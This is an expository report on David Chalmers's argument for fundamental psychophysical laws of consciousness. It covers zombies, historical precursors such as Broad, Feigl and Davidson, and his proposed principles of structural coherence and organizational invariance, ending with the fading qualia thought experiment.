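# Chalmers on psychophysical laws and the search for a fundamental theory of consciousness

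## Background: experience, physics and laws of nature

A psychophysical law is a law of nature that links physical states or processes to conscious experiences. Such a law might link a certain pattern of activity in the visual cortex to the experience of seeing red, or determine whether a given animal or machine has any experience at all. No psychophysical law is yet generally accepted, and many philosophers believe none exist. David Chalmers made the best-known case for such laws in *The Conscious Mind* (1996). He argued that nobody could derive the facts about experience from physics, however complete, and that a theory of experience must therefore add new basic laws to those of physics. He expected these laws to be few and simple.

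"Experience" here means what it is like for a subject to be in a state, such as seeing red, hearing a clarinet or feeling pain. "Consciousness" here means the same thing, although in ordinary English it also covers being awake, paying attention and being able to report one's own states. This looser usage has caused a lot of confusion, because these other things are much easier to explain than experience.

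### The hard problem

To explain how people report what they see, a neuroscientist needs to find the mechanism by which the brain picks up information about its own visual states and passes it to the systems that control speech. Finding it may take a century, but once she does, the explanation will be complete, because being able to report a state just means having some mechanism that does this. Biology has many explanations of this kind. For example, a gene is whatever stores hereditary information and transmits it to the next generation, and DNA does this. Anyone who accepted both points and still asked why DNA counts as a gene would have misunderstood the word.

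Explaining what the brain does seems to leave open why experience accompanies it. Someone could know how the brain discriminates wavelengths, combines the result with other information, and produces the words "that is red", and still wonder why this activity comes with an experience of red. Chalmers calls questions about what the brain does the "easy" problems and the question of why there is also experience the "hard problem", and both labels have remained in use. He does not dispute that physics can explain behaviour, but he argues that an explanation of behaviour is the wrong kind of explanation to solve the hard problem.

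Chalmers also concedes that he cannot prove that there is a further question. His case ultimately rests on an intuition that some philosophers lack or distrust. He reports informal surveys in which people sided with him by two or three to one, a ratio that held fairly steady among academics and students in several fields. These surveys are evidence that the intuition is common, but they hardly show that it is correct.

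### Two kinds of dependence

Nearly everyone in this debate agrees that experience depends on the brain. They disagree about how strong the dependence is, and Chalmers uses supervenience to state the disagreement. One set of facts, the A-facts, supervenes on another set, the B-facts, if no two possible situations have the same B-facts and different A-facts. (Chalmers uses the letters the other way round.) The strength of this relation depends largely on which situations count as possible.

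Logical supervenience uses the widest sense of possibility. A situation is logically possible if one can describe it without contradiction, whatever the laws of nature are. A flying telephone is logically possible, but a male vixen is not. The A-facts supervene logically on the B-facts when no coherently describable world has the same B-facts and different A-facts. For example, the liquidity of a glass of water supervenes logically on the position and motion of every molecule and the forces between them. The molecules slide past one another, stay close together and take the shape of the glass, and there is nothing more to being liquid than that. One cannot coherently describe a world in which the same molecules behave in the same way but the water is not liquid. Chalmers's own example is a living kangaroo. Any world that matches ours physically will contain a matching kangaroo, and it will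 be alive. A being who knew every microphysical fact and had the concept of life could work out which things were alive without further information.

Natural supervenience is weaker. Here the B-facts fix the A-facts only given the laws of nature that in fact hold. Chalmers illustrates it with a mole of an ideal gas, whose pressure *p*, volume *V* and temperature *T* obey the law

*pV* = *KT*,

where *K* is a constant. In our world two moles of gas at the same temperature and volume always have the same pressure. But there is no contradiction in a world where *K* is larger and the pressure correspondingly higher, so temperature and volume determine pressure only with the help of a law.

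In the gas example, pressure depends on a law of nature only because the starting facts are limited to temperature, volume and quantity. It follows logically once the remaining physical facts are included, among which Chalmers counts the basic laws of physics. He thinks the same is true of almost everything, including tables and kangaroos. His candidate for a rare exception is experience, which would supervene on the physical facts naturally but not logically. He thinks it very likely that any two creatures in our world with physically identical brains and bodies have the same experiences. Yet it seems coherent to suppose that a physical duplicate of a conscious person has different experiences, or none. If this is right, only a law of nature guarantees the link between brain and experience. Chalmers borrows an image from the philosopher Saul Kripke, in which God, having created all the physical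 facts, would need to do nothing more to create kangaroos but would have to lay down a law to ensure experience.

One can coherently describe a world that is physically identical to ours but also contains angels made of nonphysical stuff, which breed and evolve. That world differs from ours biologically, so under the definition as it stands, even biology would fail to supervene on physics. Chalmers therefore makes supervenience a claim about our world in particular: biology supervenes on physics if no physical duplicate of our world could lack any of the life that ours contains. The world with angels lacks none of that life, so it is no longer a counterexample. A physical duplicate without experience would still be a counterexample to the supervenience of experience, because it would lack something that ours has.

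### A world without experience

Chalmers's most famous argument is based on such a duplicate, whose inhabitants philosophers call zombies. Zombies behave exactly as we do, and even write books about consciousness, but there is nothing it is like to be one. Robert Kirk had already used them in 1974 to argue against physicalism, the view that the physical facts fix all the facts without any further laws. Chalmers calls this view materialism. In outline, the argument is as follows.

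1. One can coherently conceive of a world that is physically identical to ours, in every particle and every physical law, but in which nobody has any experience.
2. If one can coherently conceive of such a world, then it is possible.
3. If it is possible, then the physical facts do not by themselves fix the facts about experience.
4. So physicalism is false.

Some physicalists reject the first step. They say that the zombie world only seems coherent, and that we would see the contradiction in it if we understood the brain well enough. Most of the controversy, however, concerns the second step, from what we can conceive to what is possible. Aranyosi (2010), in *A new argument for mind-brain identity*, quotes a later and more general version by Chalmers that relies on the same step. It infers a gap in reality from the gap between what we can know from physics and what we can know about experience.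 One can accept the gap in knowledge without accepting the gap in reality. Aranyosi points out that Thomas Nagel and Joseph Levine, who did much to make the gap in knowledge vivid, did not take it to refute physicalism. Similarly, a person who knows no chemistry can apparently conceive of water without hydrogen, although this is impossible because water is H₂O. Many physicalists hold that experiences are identical to brain processes, and that this identity, like that of water and H₂O, is discovered empirically. Chalmers replies that cases like water concern the way we describe possible worlds, and do not rule out any world that we can coherently conceive.

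This argument has a large literature, but the rest of this report is about what follows if it succeeds. Experience would still depend on the brain, since anaesthetics abolish it and blows to the head alter it. But because this connection would not be logically necessary, it would have to hold by laws of nature additional to those of physics.

### Fechner's laws and Chalmers's

The word "psychophysical" is a good deal older than this dispute, and in psychology it usually refers to something else. In 1860 the German scientist Gustav Fechner founded the field of psychophysics, which measures how sensation varies with the strength of a stimulus. He built on a finding of Ernst Weber's, that the smallest change people can notice in a stimulus is a roughly constant fraction of its intensity. If *I* is the intensity and Δ*I* the smallest noticeable change, then Δ*I*/*I* is constant. Fechner assumed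 that every barely noticeable step adds the same amount to the sensation, and adding up the steps gave him

*S* = *k* log(*I*/*I*₀),

where *S* is the strength of the sensation, *I*₀ is the weakest stimulus a person can detect, and *k* is a constant. Each doubling of the stimulus, on this law, adds an equal amount to the sensation.

Fechner's law relates a stimulus outside the body to a sensation that the subject judges or reports. The sense organ, the nerves and the brain lie between the two, and a change in any of them can alter the relation. The laws Chalmers has in mind would connect an experience directly with the physical process on which it depends. Fechner wanted such laws too, under the name of "inner psychophysics", but he had no means of observing the brain process. More fundamentally, the inhabitants of a zombie world would give the same answers in Fechner's experiments as we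 do, and so produce the same curve. A law that related only stimuli and reports would therefore hold in that world as well, and would not establish whether anyone there felt anything.

### Broad's archangel

Philosophers had proposed basic laws of the second kind well before 1996. The Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad arrived at them through the dispute over whether life is a mechanism. In *Mechanism and Its Alternatives*, Broad (1925) asked whether one could in theory deduce the behaviour of every complex thing from the behaviour of its parts in isolation or in simpler wholes. Someone who had never seen a clock could predict what it does from its construction and the general laws of mechanics. In 1925, nobody could do the same for a chemical compound such as silver chloride without examining samples of it. Broad thought it possible, though unproven, that this limit was permanent, and that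 at certain levels of complexity new laws hold which do not follow from the laws of the levels below. He called them "trans-ordinal laws" because they connect the properties of things of one order, such as chemical compounds, with those of the next order up, such as living bodies. He saw nothing unscientific in them. Once known, a trans-ordinal law supports predictions as well as any other law, and it is peculiar only in that we must observe an instance before we can discover it.

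Broad treated qualities such as colours and smells separately, and he was confident about them. He imagined a "mathematical archangel" with unlimited powers of calculation and the ability to perceive the structure of atoms directly. If chemistry is mechanical, the archangel could deduce the structure of ammonia, that it dissolves readily in water, and what it does to the lining of the nose and the olfactory nerves. But he could not know how it smells, or that it smells at all, unless somebody told him or he had smelled it himself. Broad called the laws that connect microscopic events with such qualities "trans-physical". They are closer precursors of Chalmers's laws than the trans-ordinal laws are, although Broad left open whether colours and smells belong to objects or only appear to observers.

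Quantum theory later explained the chemical bond, so silver chloride is no longer a promising example of an irreducible law. Broad had allowed for this. He thought a law within the physical world might always seem irreducible only because we know too little about small structures or our mathematics is too weak. He denied that this could be true of the smell of ammonia, and better chemistry has not so far explained it. Broad also argued that colour, temperature, sound and smell are irreducibly different kinds of quality, so each needs at least one law of its own. Even a general law for colour would not have let anyone predict sky-blue in particular. This is hard to reconcile with Chalmers's hope for a few simple laws.

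### Feigl's danglers

The philosopher of science Herbert Feigl called such laws "nomological danglers" (from the Greek *nomos*, law), a name their critics still use. In a 1958 essay, reissued with a postscript as Feigl (1967), *The "Mental" and the "Physical"*, he considered what would follow if the vocabulary of experience could not be reduced to that of physics. We would then have to accept laws that correlate brain events with "raw feels", his term for experiences. He called these laws danglers because they would be attached to the network of scientific laws but not integrated into it.

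Feigl gave two reasons for finding psychophysical laws odd. First, other laws connect events that any competent observer can check, but these would connect a brain event that anyone can check with an experience that only its subject can verify directly. The presence or absence of the experience would therefore make no difference to the public evidence. Second, no one could derive these laws from any future physics or biology, however rich.

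He thought the correlations could be discovered. He imagined an "autocerebroscope", a device with which a person could watch an image of her own brain activity while attending to her growing anger or to a tune, and note which went with which. He also expected one law to cover many experiences: different loudnesses of middle C, for instance, probably correspond to different values of some quantity in the temporal lobe. He was more careful than many later writers to separate psychophysics, which starts from the stimulus, from "psychophysiology", which starts from the brain. But he objected to treating the correlations as ultimate. If the raw feel is the brain process, as he went on to argue, no laws are left to dangle. J. J. C. Smart took over the phrase in 1959 but applied it to the sensations instead of the laws.

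### Davidson's denial

Feigl disliked psychophysical laws but thought them coherent. In *Mental Events* (1970), the American philosopher Donald Davidson went further and denied that there could be any strict psychophysical laws, meaning laws without exceptions. He started from three principles that seem to conflict: some mental events cause physical events or are caused by them; a strict law covers every case of causation; and no strict laws can predict or explain mental events. His solution was that every mental event with physical causes or effects is itself a physical event, and that the strict law applies to it under its physical description. He called this position "anomalous monism" because it holds that there is one kind of event but no strict law for the mental as such.

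An example illustrates Davidson's reason for the third principle. Suppose we try to define belief in purely behavioural terms, and say that a man believes there is life on Mars if he answers "yes" when asked. His answer shows that he has the belief only if he understands English, meant to make the sound, and understood what he was being asked. Each repair adds another mental condition, and Davidson saw no end to the process, because beliefs and desires lead to action only in combination with other beliefs and desires. The underlying reason is that we credit people with the attitudes that make reasonable sense of what they do. For example, a person's wish to practise law and belief that he needs the training together justify his plan to go to law school. Physical states do not justify one another in this way, and Davidson inferred that the mental and physical vocabularies do not combine into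 strict laws.

Davidson's argument, if it works, applies to beliefs and desires. A tickle has no content that could justify anything, so pains and tickles appear to fall outside the argument's reach, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism*. Davidson himself picked out the mental by the verbs that report attitudes, such as "believes" and "intends", and wondered whether pains and afterimages would qualify. His criterion does include them, but only because it includes every event. Even a collision of two distant stars counts as mental if someone describes it as simultaneous with Jones's noticing that a pencil has started to roll across his desk. A defender of Chalmers could therefore accept all that Davidson wrote about belief and still look for laws of sensation, such as a law connecting a state of the visual cortex with an experience of red. Conscious thoughts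 are a harder case. It is arguably like something to think that it is raining, and the thought also has a content that can justify taking an umbrella. Laws that covered every experience would therefore have to cover some states of the kind that Davidson thought no strict law could capture.

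## Chalmers's case for fundamental laws of consciousness

Although Davidson denied that there are strict psychophysical laws, he accepted that the mental supervenes on the physical, so two physically identical people could not differ mentally. Chalmers points out, in an endnote to *The Conscious Mind*, that this seems to imply strict laws. Suppose *P* is a physical state specified down to the last particle. If everything in state *P* must be in a certain mental state *M*, then "whatever is in *P* is in *M*" is a law without exceptions. He calls such laws "pointwise", and suggests that Davidson meant to deny only more interesting laws, which would connect broad types of mental state, such as belief, with physical states. Pointwise laws would be of little use to a scientist, because there would be one for every total state a brain could be in, and no brain is likely to be in the same total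 state twice. In the book, Chalmers looks for a small number of fundamental laws that underlie them.

### The argument

Chalmers spreads his argument for such laws over several chapters. Put together, it runs as follows.

1. In our world, experience depends systematically on physical processes.
2. The physical facts, including the laws of physics, do not entail the facts about experience.
3. If experience depends systematically on physical processes, but the physical facts do not entail it, then the dependence holds by a law of nature.
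4. Every law of nature is either fundamental or a consequence of fundamental laws.
5. So some fundamental laws lie outside physics, and a complete theory of the world has to include them.

The conclusion uses premise 2 a second time. If the law connecting brain and experience followed from the laws of physics alone, the physical facts would entail the facts about experience, contradicting premise 2. At least one of the fundamental laws behind it must therefore lie outside physics. But these steps don't show that the laws are few or simple. The argument would succeed even if all the pointwise laws were fundamental, and Chalmers needs a further argument to rule that out.

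Chalmers assumes premise 1 more than he argues for it. He remarks that experience appears to depend on physical structure in all the familiar cases, and that the zombie argument gives no reason to doubt this. He also thinks experience depends on the inside of the body, because hallucinations and illusions show that a person's internal state, rather than her surroundings, is directly responsible for what she experiences. These observations support a correlation between brain and experience, but they do not establish his belief that physical duplicates in our world never differ in their experiences, since nobody has ever examined a pair of duplicates. The remaining support for the premise comes from his conviction, stated in the introduction, that consciousness is a natural phenomenon and that natural phenomena obey fundamental laws. Anyone who shares this conviction already believes that laws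 govern experience, so the argument adds only the claim that physics does not supply those laws.

Chalmers devotes most of his argument to premise 2. Besides the zombie world, he imagines a world physically identical to ours in which people's experiences are inverted, so that they might have the experience we call red when they look at grass. If both worlds are possible, physics doesn't determine whether a brain process comes with experience or which experience it comes with, so a psychophysical law would have to determine both.

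Chalmers also argues from the content of physical theories. Physicists describe the structure of physical processes and their dynamics, or how they change over time. Newton used a flat space, Einstein a curved space-time, and quantum theorists use an abstract space of wave functions, each with different equations for what happens there. Chalmers argues that one can derive only more facts about structure and dynamics from facts of that kind. He thinks these are enough to explain life, learning and the weather, because there is nothing else to explain in those cases, but not enough to explain experience. He means the argument to cover future physics too. For instance, the physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff suggested that the physical basis of experience is quantum events in microtubules, which are protein structures inside neurons. Chalmers replies that it is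 just as hard to see why experience should accompany those events as any other process in the brain.

Physicalists who do not share the intuition behind the hard problem will say that experience is just more structure and dynamics, and Chalmers doubts that argument can change their minds. The physicalist philosopher David Lewis seems to have seen the dispute in much the same way. In a comment that Chalmers quotes on his web page for the book, Lewis wrote that materialists could not accuse Chalmers of overlooking their objections, and could only disagree about how to weigh the considerations.

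Premise 3 excludes two alternatives. The first is that experience has matched brain activity so far by a huge coincidence, in which case nobody would have reason to expect pain from the next pinch. The second is that a tie stronger than a law of nature connects them, one that holds in every possible world even though nobody could discover it by analysing concepts. Physicalists who identify experiences with brain processes believe in such a tie, so they reject the argument at this point. They compare it to the identity of water and H₂O, but Chalmers does not accept the comparison and sees no independent reason to believe in such a tie.

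Premise 4 is the least controversial. The law by which experience depends on the brain might follow from more basic laws, and those from still more basic ones, but Chalmers assumes that explanation must stop somewhere, as it does in physics.

### Laws that leave physics untouched

Chalmers calls his proposed laws "supervenience laws". They would specify which experience accompanies a given physical condition, without giving the experience any physical effect. For example, a law might pair a certain pattern of activity in the visual cortex with an experience of red. Physicists could discover this law without correcting their theories, because every particle would still move as those theories predict. They would have to correct them if they discovered that an experience of red makes nearby neurons fire more often than physics predicts, but Chalmers proposes no laws of that kind. He accepts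 causal closure, the claim that every physical event has a sufficient physical cause, because he thinks the best current science supports it, though he has a small reservation about quantum indeterminacy. The zombie argument does not establish causal closure, and a dualist could reject it.

If the laws have this form, experience needs no starting conditions of its own. In Chalmers's extension of Kripke's image, God fixes all the laws and then needs to add only the physical facts at one moment, and perhaps the outcomes of any random processes. All later facts, about experience as well as matter, follow from these.

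The philosopher Richard Warner doubted that such laws could leave physics unchanged. He argued that if a brain process produces an experience, some physical quantity must decrease, which would violate conservation laws. In *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness* (1997), a response to 26 commentaries on his work, Chalmers sees no reason to accept this, since a process might meet the physical condition for an experience without any such loss. Chalmers seems right. Warner treats experience as a product, like the heat from friction, but a supervenience law need only specify which experience is present when a condition holds. It is harder to see what effect an experience could have if every physical event already has a physical cause.

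Chalmers calls his position "naturalistic dualism". It is a property dualism, which holds that people have experiences in addition to their physical properties. Unlike Descartes, Chalmers does not posit a separate mental substance that acts on the body. He holds that facts about experience do not follow from the physical facts, whereas facts about biological fitness do, even though fitness is not a term of physics either. He calls the position naturalistic because it holds that everything in the world, including experience, results from basic properties and laws, and because it contradicts nothing in current science. The position also does not make the evolution of consciousness especially mysterious. The psychophysical laws have always held, though perhaps for a long time nothing met their conditions. Once suitable brains had evolved, experience came with them under these laws, so natural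 selection did not need to favour conscious creatures over zombies. It could not have done so, because zombies would leave just as many offspring.

Chalmers suspects that many people who call themselves materialists already hold this view. They say that the mind "arises" from the brain, but would not normally say that learning arises from the brain, because learning is simply a process in it. This is thin evidence, because people also say that traffic jams arise from the way people drive, even though a traffic jam is nothing more than a lot of cars.

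### What Chalmers takes from physics

Chalmers models his theory on fundamental physics. Physicists accept features such as mass and space-time as basic, without deriving them from anything simpler, and look for the laws that relate them. They cannot explain the most basic of these laws. Chalmers proposes to treat experience the same way, and cites electromagnetism as a precedent. In the nineteenth century, physicists tried and failed to explain electromagnetic phenomena by mechanical principles they already understood. They had to accept charge and electromagnetic forces as fundamental, and James Clerk Maxwell introduced new fundamental laws for them. Chalmers also cites Maxwell in answer to Ockham's razor, the rule that one should not posit more than one needs. Maxwell gave up a simpler picture of the world because the phenomena required it, and Chalmers believes that experience requires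 the same. By analogy with physics, he expects the fundamental laws to be simple, perhaps simple enough to write on the front of a T-shirt, and expects researchers to find higher-level laws first.

This last expectation rests on a distinction between fundamental and nonbasic laws. A fundamental law does not follow from any more basic law, while a nonbasic law is a higher-level regularity that follows from the fundamental laws together with the relevant physical facts. The principles of thermodynamics, which concern heat and pressure, are nonbasic because they follow from the statistical behaviour of vast numbers of molecules, but physicists used them well before anyone derived them this way. A nonbasic psychophysical law might connect experience with some complex organization of the brain. Chalmers thinks it would be odd if the universe had fundamental laws about anything so complex. He expects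 nonbasic laws to guide the search for fundamental ones, since proposed fundamental laws that conflicted with them would probably be wrong.

On Chalmers's account, Broad's trans-physical law for the smell of ammonia would not be basic. It would follow, along with the laws for every other smell and colour, from a few laws that don't refer to ammonia or noses.

### A prediction worked through

Nobody has yet found a fundamental psychophysical law, so a derivation from one can only be schematic. Suppose Anna is looking at a ripe tomato.

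1. *P* is a complete physical description of Anna's brain at that moment.
2. *P* entails that in some process in her brain, a certain physical quantity *F* has the value *f*.
3. By a fundamental psychophysical law, any process in which *F* has a value *x* comes with an experience of quality *g*(*x*), where the function *g* is part of the law.
4. So Anna has an experience of quality *g*(*f*), which is the experience of red.

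If the tomato were green, *F* would have a different value and the law would yield a different experience. Lines 1 and 2 are also true of Anna's zombie twin, but the law in line 3 does not hold in the twin's world, so nothing follows about the twin's experience. The example also shows how one law could replace many pointwise laws. If a single molecule in Anna's brain moves, her brain enters a new total state, which has its own pointwise law. But the same fundamental law covers both states as long as *F* still has the value *f*.

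The law in line 3 is not enough to predict that something has no experience. A stone without *F* might still have experience under some other law. Chalmers argues that any full description of the world has to end with the clause "That's all", since no list of the things that exist implies that nothing else exists. Given this clause and all the psychophysical laws, one could also deduce where experience is absent.

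*Wise incomprehension*, a review of the book in Times Higher Education, objected that if only a law of nature connects experience to the brain, then worlds of pure spirits are possible as well as zombie worlds, and the view is close to Descartes's. The reviewer also asked where such disembodied experiences would come from and how they would be connected with the rest of nature. Chalmers's view does seem to allow these worlds, but they differ from ours in their laws or in what they contain. Their possibility does not weaken the connection between brain and experience in our world, just as the possibility of worlds without gravity does not make objects here less likely to fall.

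According to Chalmers, researchers already use nonbasic laws to make predictions about experience. Someone who studies colour vision can find out which similarities among stimuli the visual system registers and makes available to the rest of the brain. If she assumes that experiences resemble one another in the same pattern, she can predict that orange will look more like red than like blue. Her assumption is an instance of a nonbasic law that Chalmers proposes. It yields only the relations among colour experiences, so she would make the same prediction for a person whose colour experiences were systematically inverted. She would need a more specific law to predict which experience a tomato produces.

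### Explanation or mere correlation

With a full set of psychophysical laws, a scientist could explain why a person has an experience of red, rather than one of green or none at all, but not why experience exists. Chalmers considers this normal for a fundamental theory, since physicists explain why particular pieces of matter behave as they do without deriving the existence of matter from anything more basic. In *Dreams of a Final Theory* (1992), the physicist Steven Weinberg conceded that a final theory in physics might explain only the "objective correlates" of consciousness, but he thought that this would be pretty close to an explanation of consciousness itself. Chalmers thinks this is not close enough, because it leaves out part of what happens in the world.

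The philosopher Eugene Mills complained that Chalmers's theory would itself be only a sophisticated set of correlations. He compared the appeal to psychophysical laws to explaining why a sheep is black by pointing out that it belongs to the class of black things. Chalmers replies that the sheep explanation is as complex as the fact it is supposed to explain, whereas a fundamental law would be far simpler than the many correlations that follow from it. He gives the example of Newton, who did not just record how long apples take to fall from various heights but explained all these falls by one simple force. We count this as a good explanation even though Newton could not explain why the force exists.

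This reply makes simplicity essential to the theory. Chalmers admits that if he stopped at a principle such as "certain oscillations yield consciousness", Mills's complaint would apply, because a principle so complex and large-scale would itself need explaining. The same would be true of the pointwise laws. If nothing simpler lay behind them, the argument for fundamental laws would still hold, but by his own standard the laws would explain very little.

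Chalmers thinks that once we have a simple law connecting brain processes to experience, there is nothing further to find about how one brings about the other. He follows David Hume, who argued that we never discover a connection between cause and effect beyond the regularity itself. Newton's opponents asked how one body could act on another far away, and physicists eventually accepted not having an answer. Chalmers makes a similar point about everyday causes. An engineer can explain why pressing a remote control turns on the television by describing the circuits and the signal, but her explanation will end with laws of electromagnetism that she cannot explain.

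### Requirements for a final theory

Chalmers lists requirements for the fundamental laws, and none of the higher-level laws meets them. The fundamental laws would have to be precise, which rules out, for example, a law about information that is available to control behaviour, because availability is a matter of degree with vague boundaries. They would also have to be complete, so that anyone who knew all the physical facts about a system could predict its experiences perfectly. This includes predicting what an experience is like, as well as how it resembles other experiences, and how simple a system can become before experience vanishes.

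The laws would have to connect basic properties of experience with simple features of the physical world. The experience of a whole landscape is presumably too complex to appear in such a law, so a single hue is a better candidate. The philosopher William Robinson suggested that hues, as we experience them, have no internal structure, and Chalmers finds considerable insight in this.

Finally, the fundamental laws would have to entail the nonbasic ones and so explain why they hold, as statistical mechanics does for thermodynamics. They would also have to be both complete and simple, using only a few basic terms to yield the smell of ammonia, the feel of an itch and whatever a bat experiences when it hunts by echo. Chalmers calls this a tall order and does not expect anyone to manage it soon. He thinks that if someone did, the psychophysical laws and the laws of physics would together form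 a true theory of everything, which physics alone could not be.

### Experience or something more basic

The argument leaves open whether experience itself is fundamental. For Chalmers, experience may be as basic as mass or charge, with laws connecting it directly to physical processes. Or it may consist of more basic properties that are neither physical nor themselves experiences. He calls these "protophenomenal", from "phenomenal", which philosophers use to mean "belonging to experience". They would be related to experience as the motion of molecules is to temperature. Fundamental laws would connect physical processes to protophenomenal properties, and experience would then follow logically, without any further law.

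Protophenomenal properties might make it easier to keep the laws simple, because a few such properties could combine to form many different experiences. But Chalmers admits that it is very hard to imagine what such a property would be like. He mostly writes as if experience were basic, but he does not rule out the alternative, since the zombie argument shows at most that whatever gives rise to experience is not physical. He is also somewhat sympathetic to the idea that the physical and the experiential are two aspects of a single kind of thing, as matter and energy turned out to be. He adds that this would not be materialism, because the single kind would have to be broader than the physical.

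Many people think of physics as the science of whatever is fundamental. Chalmers accepts that, on this definition, experience would be physical if it is fundamental, and the psychophysical laws would be laws of physics. But he objects that the definition makes it trivial to call experience physical, since even ghosts would be physical if they turned out to be fundamental. He prefers to define physics as the science developed to explain observations of the external world. Physicists do not need to posit experience for that purpose, and their theories would fit the zombie world as well as ours. On this definition, his claim that physics does not entail experience could turn out to be false, if a future physical theory entailed the facts about experience without assuming any of them. He thinks the choice of word matters little, because someone who called the new laws physical would still have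 to distinguish them from the laws that predict the motion of every particle, and could not deduce from the particle laws alone that anyone feels anything.

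## The laws Chalmers proposed

In the third part of *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers tries to state some psychophysical laws. He proposes structural coherence and organizational invariance as nonbasic laws, like those of thermodynamics. Both concern what a whole brain or computer does. The double-aspect principle is his guess at the kind of fundamental law behind them. He warns that the ideas in the chapter on this principle are the most likely to be entirely wrong.

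### Structural coherence

Structural coherence relates experience to what Chalmers calls awareness. A system is aware of some information when that information is directly available for controlling a wide range of its behaviour. He started from a simpler definition, on which awareness means having information available for verbal report and deliberate action. He dropped the requirement of report because animals without language presumably have experiences. He added "directly" to exclude facts that people know but are not thinking about. In 1996 most Americans knew that Bill Clinton was president, but they had to call the fact to mind before they could use it, and until then it made no difference to their experience. What a person sees is available without this step.

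Chalmers proposes that experience and awareness in this sense always occur together, and that their structures mirror each other. His main example is colour. Colour experiences vary along three dimensions, which can be taken to be red to green, yellow to blue, and black to white, and the visual system also processes colour information along three dimensions. The visual field has a geometry as well, such as a red patch beside a yellow one. The brain must represent this geometry, since a person can point to the patches or trace their outlines. Chalmers expects a similar match for the notes of a chord and for the intensity of a pain. A more intense pain ties up more of the processes that control behaviour.

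He argues that people can describe these features of their experience and act on them, which they could not do unless the brain carried the corresponding information in a form that could affect speech and movement. The argument assumes that people's reports of their experience are broadly right, an assumption Chalmers accepts and thinks no science of consciousness could begin without. It also leaves open whether experience has further structure that never affects behaviour, or occurs where there is no awareness. Chalmers remarks that we would certainly never know if an electron had an inner life as rich as Proust's, but he dismisses such possibilities on grounds of parsimony.

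Blindsight looks like a counterexample. People with this condition have damage to the visual cortex and say that they see nothing in part of their visual field. Yet if an experimenter makes them guess whether a light in that area is red or green, they are right far more often than wrong, so they seem to have awareness without experience. Chalmers replies that the information is not directly available to them. It affects far fewer kinds of behaviour than ordinary visual information, and only emerges through prompting or a forced choice. They therefore lack both experience and awareness in his sense, or perhaps have a faint experience and a weak form of awareness.

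The philosopher Ned Block argued for the opposite mismatch, using an experiment that George Sperling published in 1960. Sperling flashed three rows of three letters, too briefly for people to read them all out. They could name the letters in any one row if asked for it, but could not then name the others. Block concluded that they experienced all nine letters but had access to only three. Chalmers answers that all nine were available at first, and that naming one row destroyed access to the rest. He can say this because he defines awareness by what information is available, not by what the subject goes on to use. But this only partly answers Block, who claims that the subjects experienced all three rows together. Any one row was available, but no subject could have reported all three.

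Chalmers's emphasis on availability also sets him apart from some physicalists who look for the functional basis of consciousness. Daniel Dennett equated consciousness with "cerebral celebrity", which information has when it actually dominates memory and the control of behaviour. Chalmers objects that we experience the edges of the visual field even though they mostly have no such influence. On David Rosenthal's theory, a mental state is conscious only if its subject has a further thought about it. Chalmers doubts that evolution would have supplied a separate thought for every detail we see.

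Chalmers concedes that clinical cases cannot refute the law. Doctors infer that a patient lacks an experience from what the patient cannot say or do, so any evidence of missing experience is also evidence of missing awareness. For the same reason, clinical cases that fit the law give it little support. Its main support, as Chalmers acknowledges, comes from each person's own case, where the match between experience and awareness is too detailed to be an accident.

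### The X-factor argument

A person's own case cannot establish that awareness is enough for experience. Awareness might come with experience only when some further condition holds, which Chalmers calls the X-factor. The X-factor could be anything that has been true of him all his life, such as being Australian, being within a hundred million miles of a star, or being David Chalmers. A law with any of these conditions would fit his evidence, but he rejects such laws because the extra condition is arbitrary and explains nothing. He compares adding one to amending Newton's third law so that it does not apply to objects made of gold.

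Chalmers thinks it is no better to require that a conscious system have living cells or human neurons. He argues that biology does not entail experience any more than functional organization does, so a psychophysical law is needed in either case. Once we have that law, he sees no further role for biology. He thinks people find the requirement tempting because they see that experience is more than functional organization, assume that everything is physical, and conclude that the missing ingredient must be biological.

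This argument is too quick, because a defender of biology could propose a law with one condition instead of awareness plus an extra one. She could say that experience goes with a certain neural process, and add that in animals this process makes information available for control. Like Chalmers's law, hers would have a single condition and fit the same observations. It is also not clearly more complicated than a law about awareness, whose boundaries Chalmers finds vague. He admits that his argument is tentative and relies heavily on simplicity, and his next chapter offers more concrete arguments for the same conclusion.

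### Organizational invariance

A functional organization is a pattern of cause and effect among the parts of a system. Chalmers specifies one by giving the number of components, the number of possible states for each, and rules for how each component's next state depends on the current states of all the components and on the system's inputs. Further rules give the outputs. Any system whose parts affect one another in this way has that organization, whether the parts are neurons or silicon chips.

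The principle of organizational invariance, one of the laws Chalmers proposed, is that any two systems with the same fine-grained functional organization, and in corresponding states, have exactly the same kind of experience. He accepts that this would hold even for a system of beer cans and ping-pong balls. An organization is fine-grained if it is detailed enough to determine everything the system is able to do. A brain has many functional organizations, depending on how finely one divides it, and a description that treats each hemisphere as a single component leaves out nearly everything that produces behaviour. Chalmers usually takes the brain's components to be neurons, though he allows that a higher or lower level might be right.

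Block had used systems like this to argue for the opposite conclusion. In 1978 he imagined the people of China each playing the part of a neuron and signalling to one another by radio. It seems absurd that the nation as a whole would then have experiences of its own. Chalmers replies that it seems just as unlikely that a lump of grey matter should have them. Sped up a millionfold and shrunk to the size of a head, the population would look a lot like a brain, with tiny people in place of the neurons. He also answers the worry that the Bolivian economy, or the contents of a pail, might acquire the right organization by accident. A system with a billion parts, each with ten possible states, has ten to the power of a billion overall states. Every one of them would have to lead reliably to the right next state, which is extremely unlikely to happen by chance.

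### Fading qualia

Chalmers supports organizational invariance with two thought experiments about qualia, the felt qualities of experience. He believes that a functional duplicate without experience is logically possible, but he uses these thought experiments, including one about fading qualia, to try to show that such a duplicate is very unlikely to be possible under the laws of our world.

1. Suppose that a silicon system, Robot, has the same functional organization as a conscious person but has no experience.
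2. In principle, surgeons could turn the person into a copy of Robot by replacing neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every input as the neurons did. The functional organization, and therefore the behaviour, would stay the same throughout.
3. Somewhere along the way experience would disappear, either all at once or gradually.
4. If it disappeared all at once, the replacement of a single neuron, or even of a few molecules inside one, would abolish a rich field of experience. No known fundamental law has a jump of this kind.
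5. If it disappeared gradually, someone partway through the series would have faint experiences while sincerely describing them as vivid.
6. Both outcomes are implausible, so Robot very probably has experience after all.

Chalmers calls someone at the halfway point Joe. At a basketball game, Joe exclaims at the bright red and yellow uniforms, but he experiences only a tepid pink and a murky brown. He complains of a throbbing headache but feels only a very mild twinge. Some patients with brain damage deny that they are blind, but their reasoning is impaired, while Joe's mental processes all work as they did before. Yet he is wrong about nearly everything he experiences, and can never find out. Chalmers finds this much harder to believe than the idea that the chips preserve experience.

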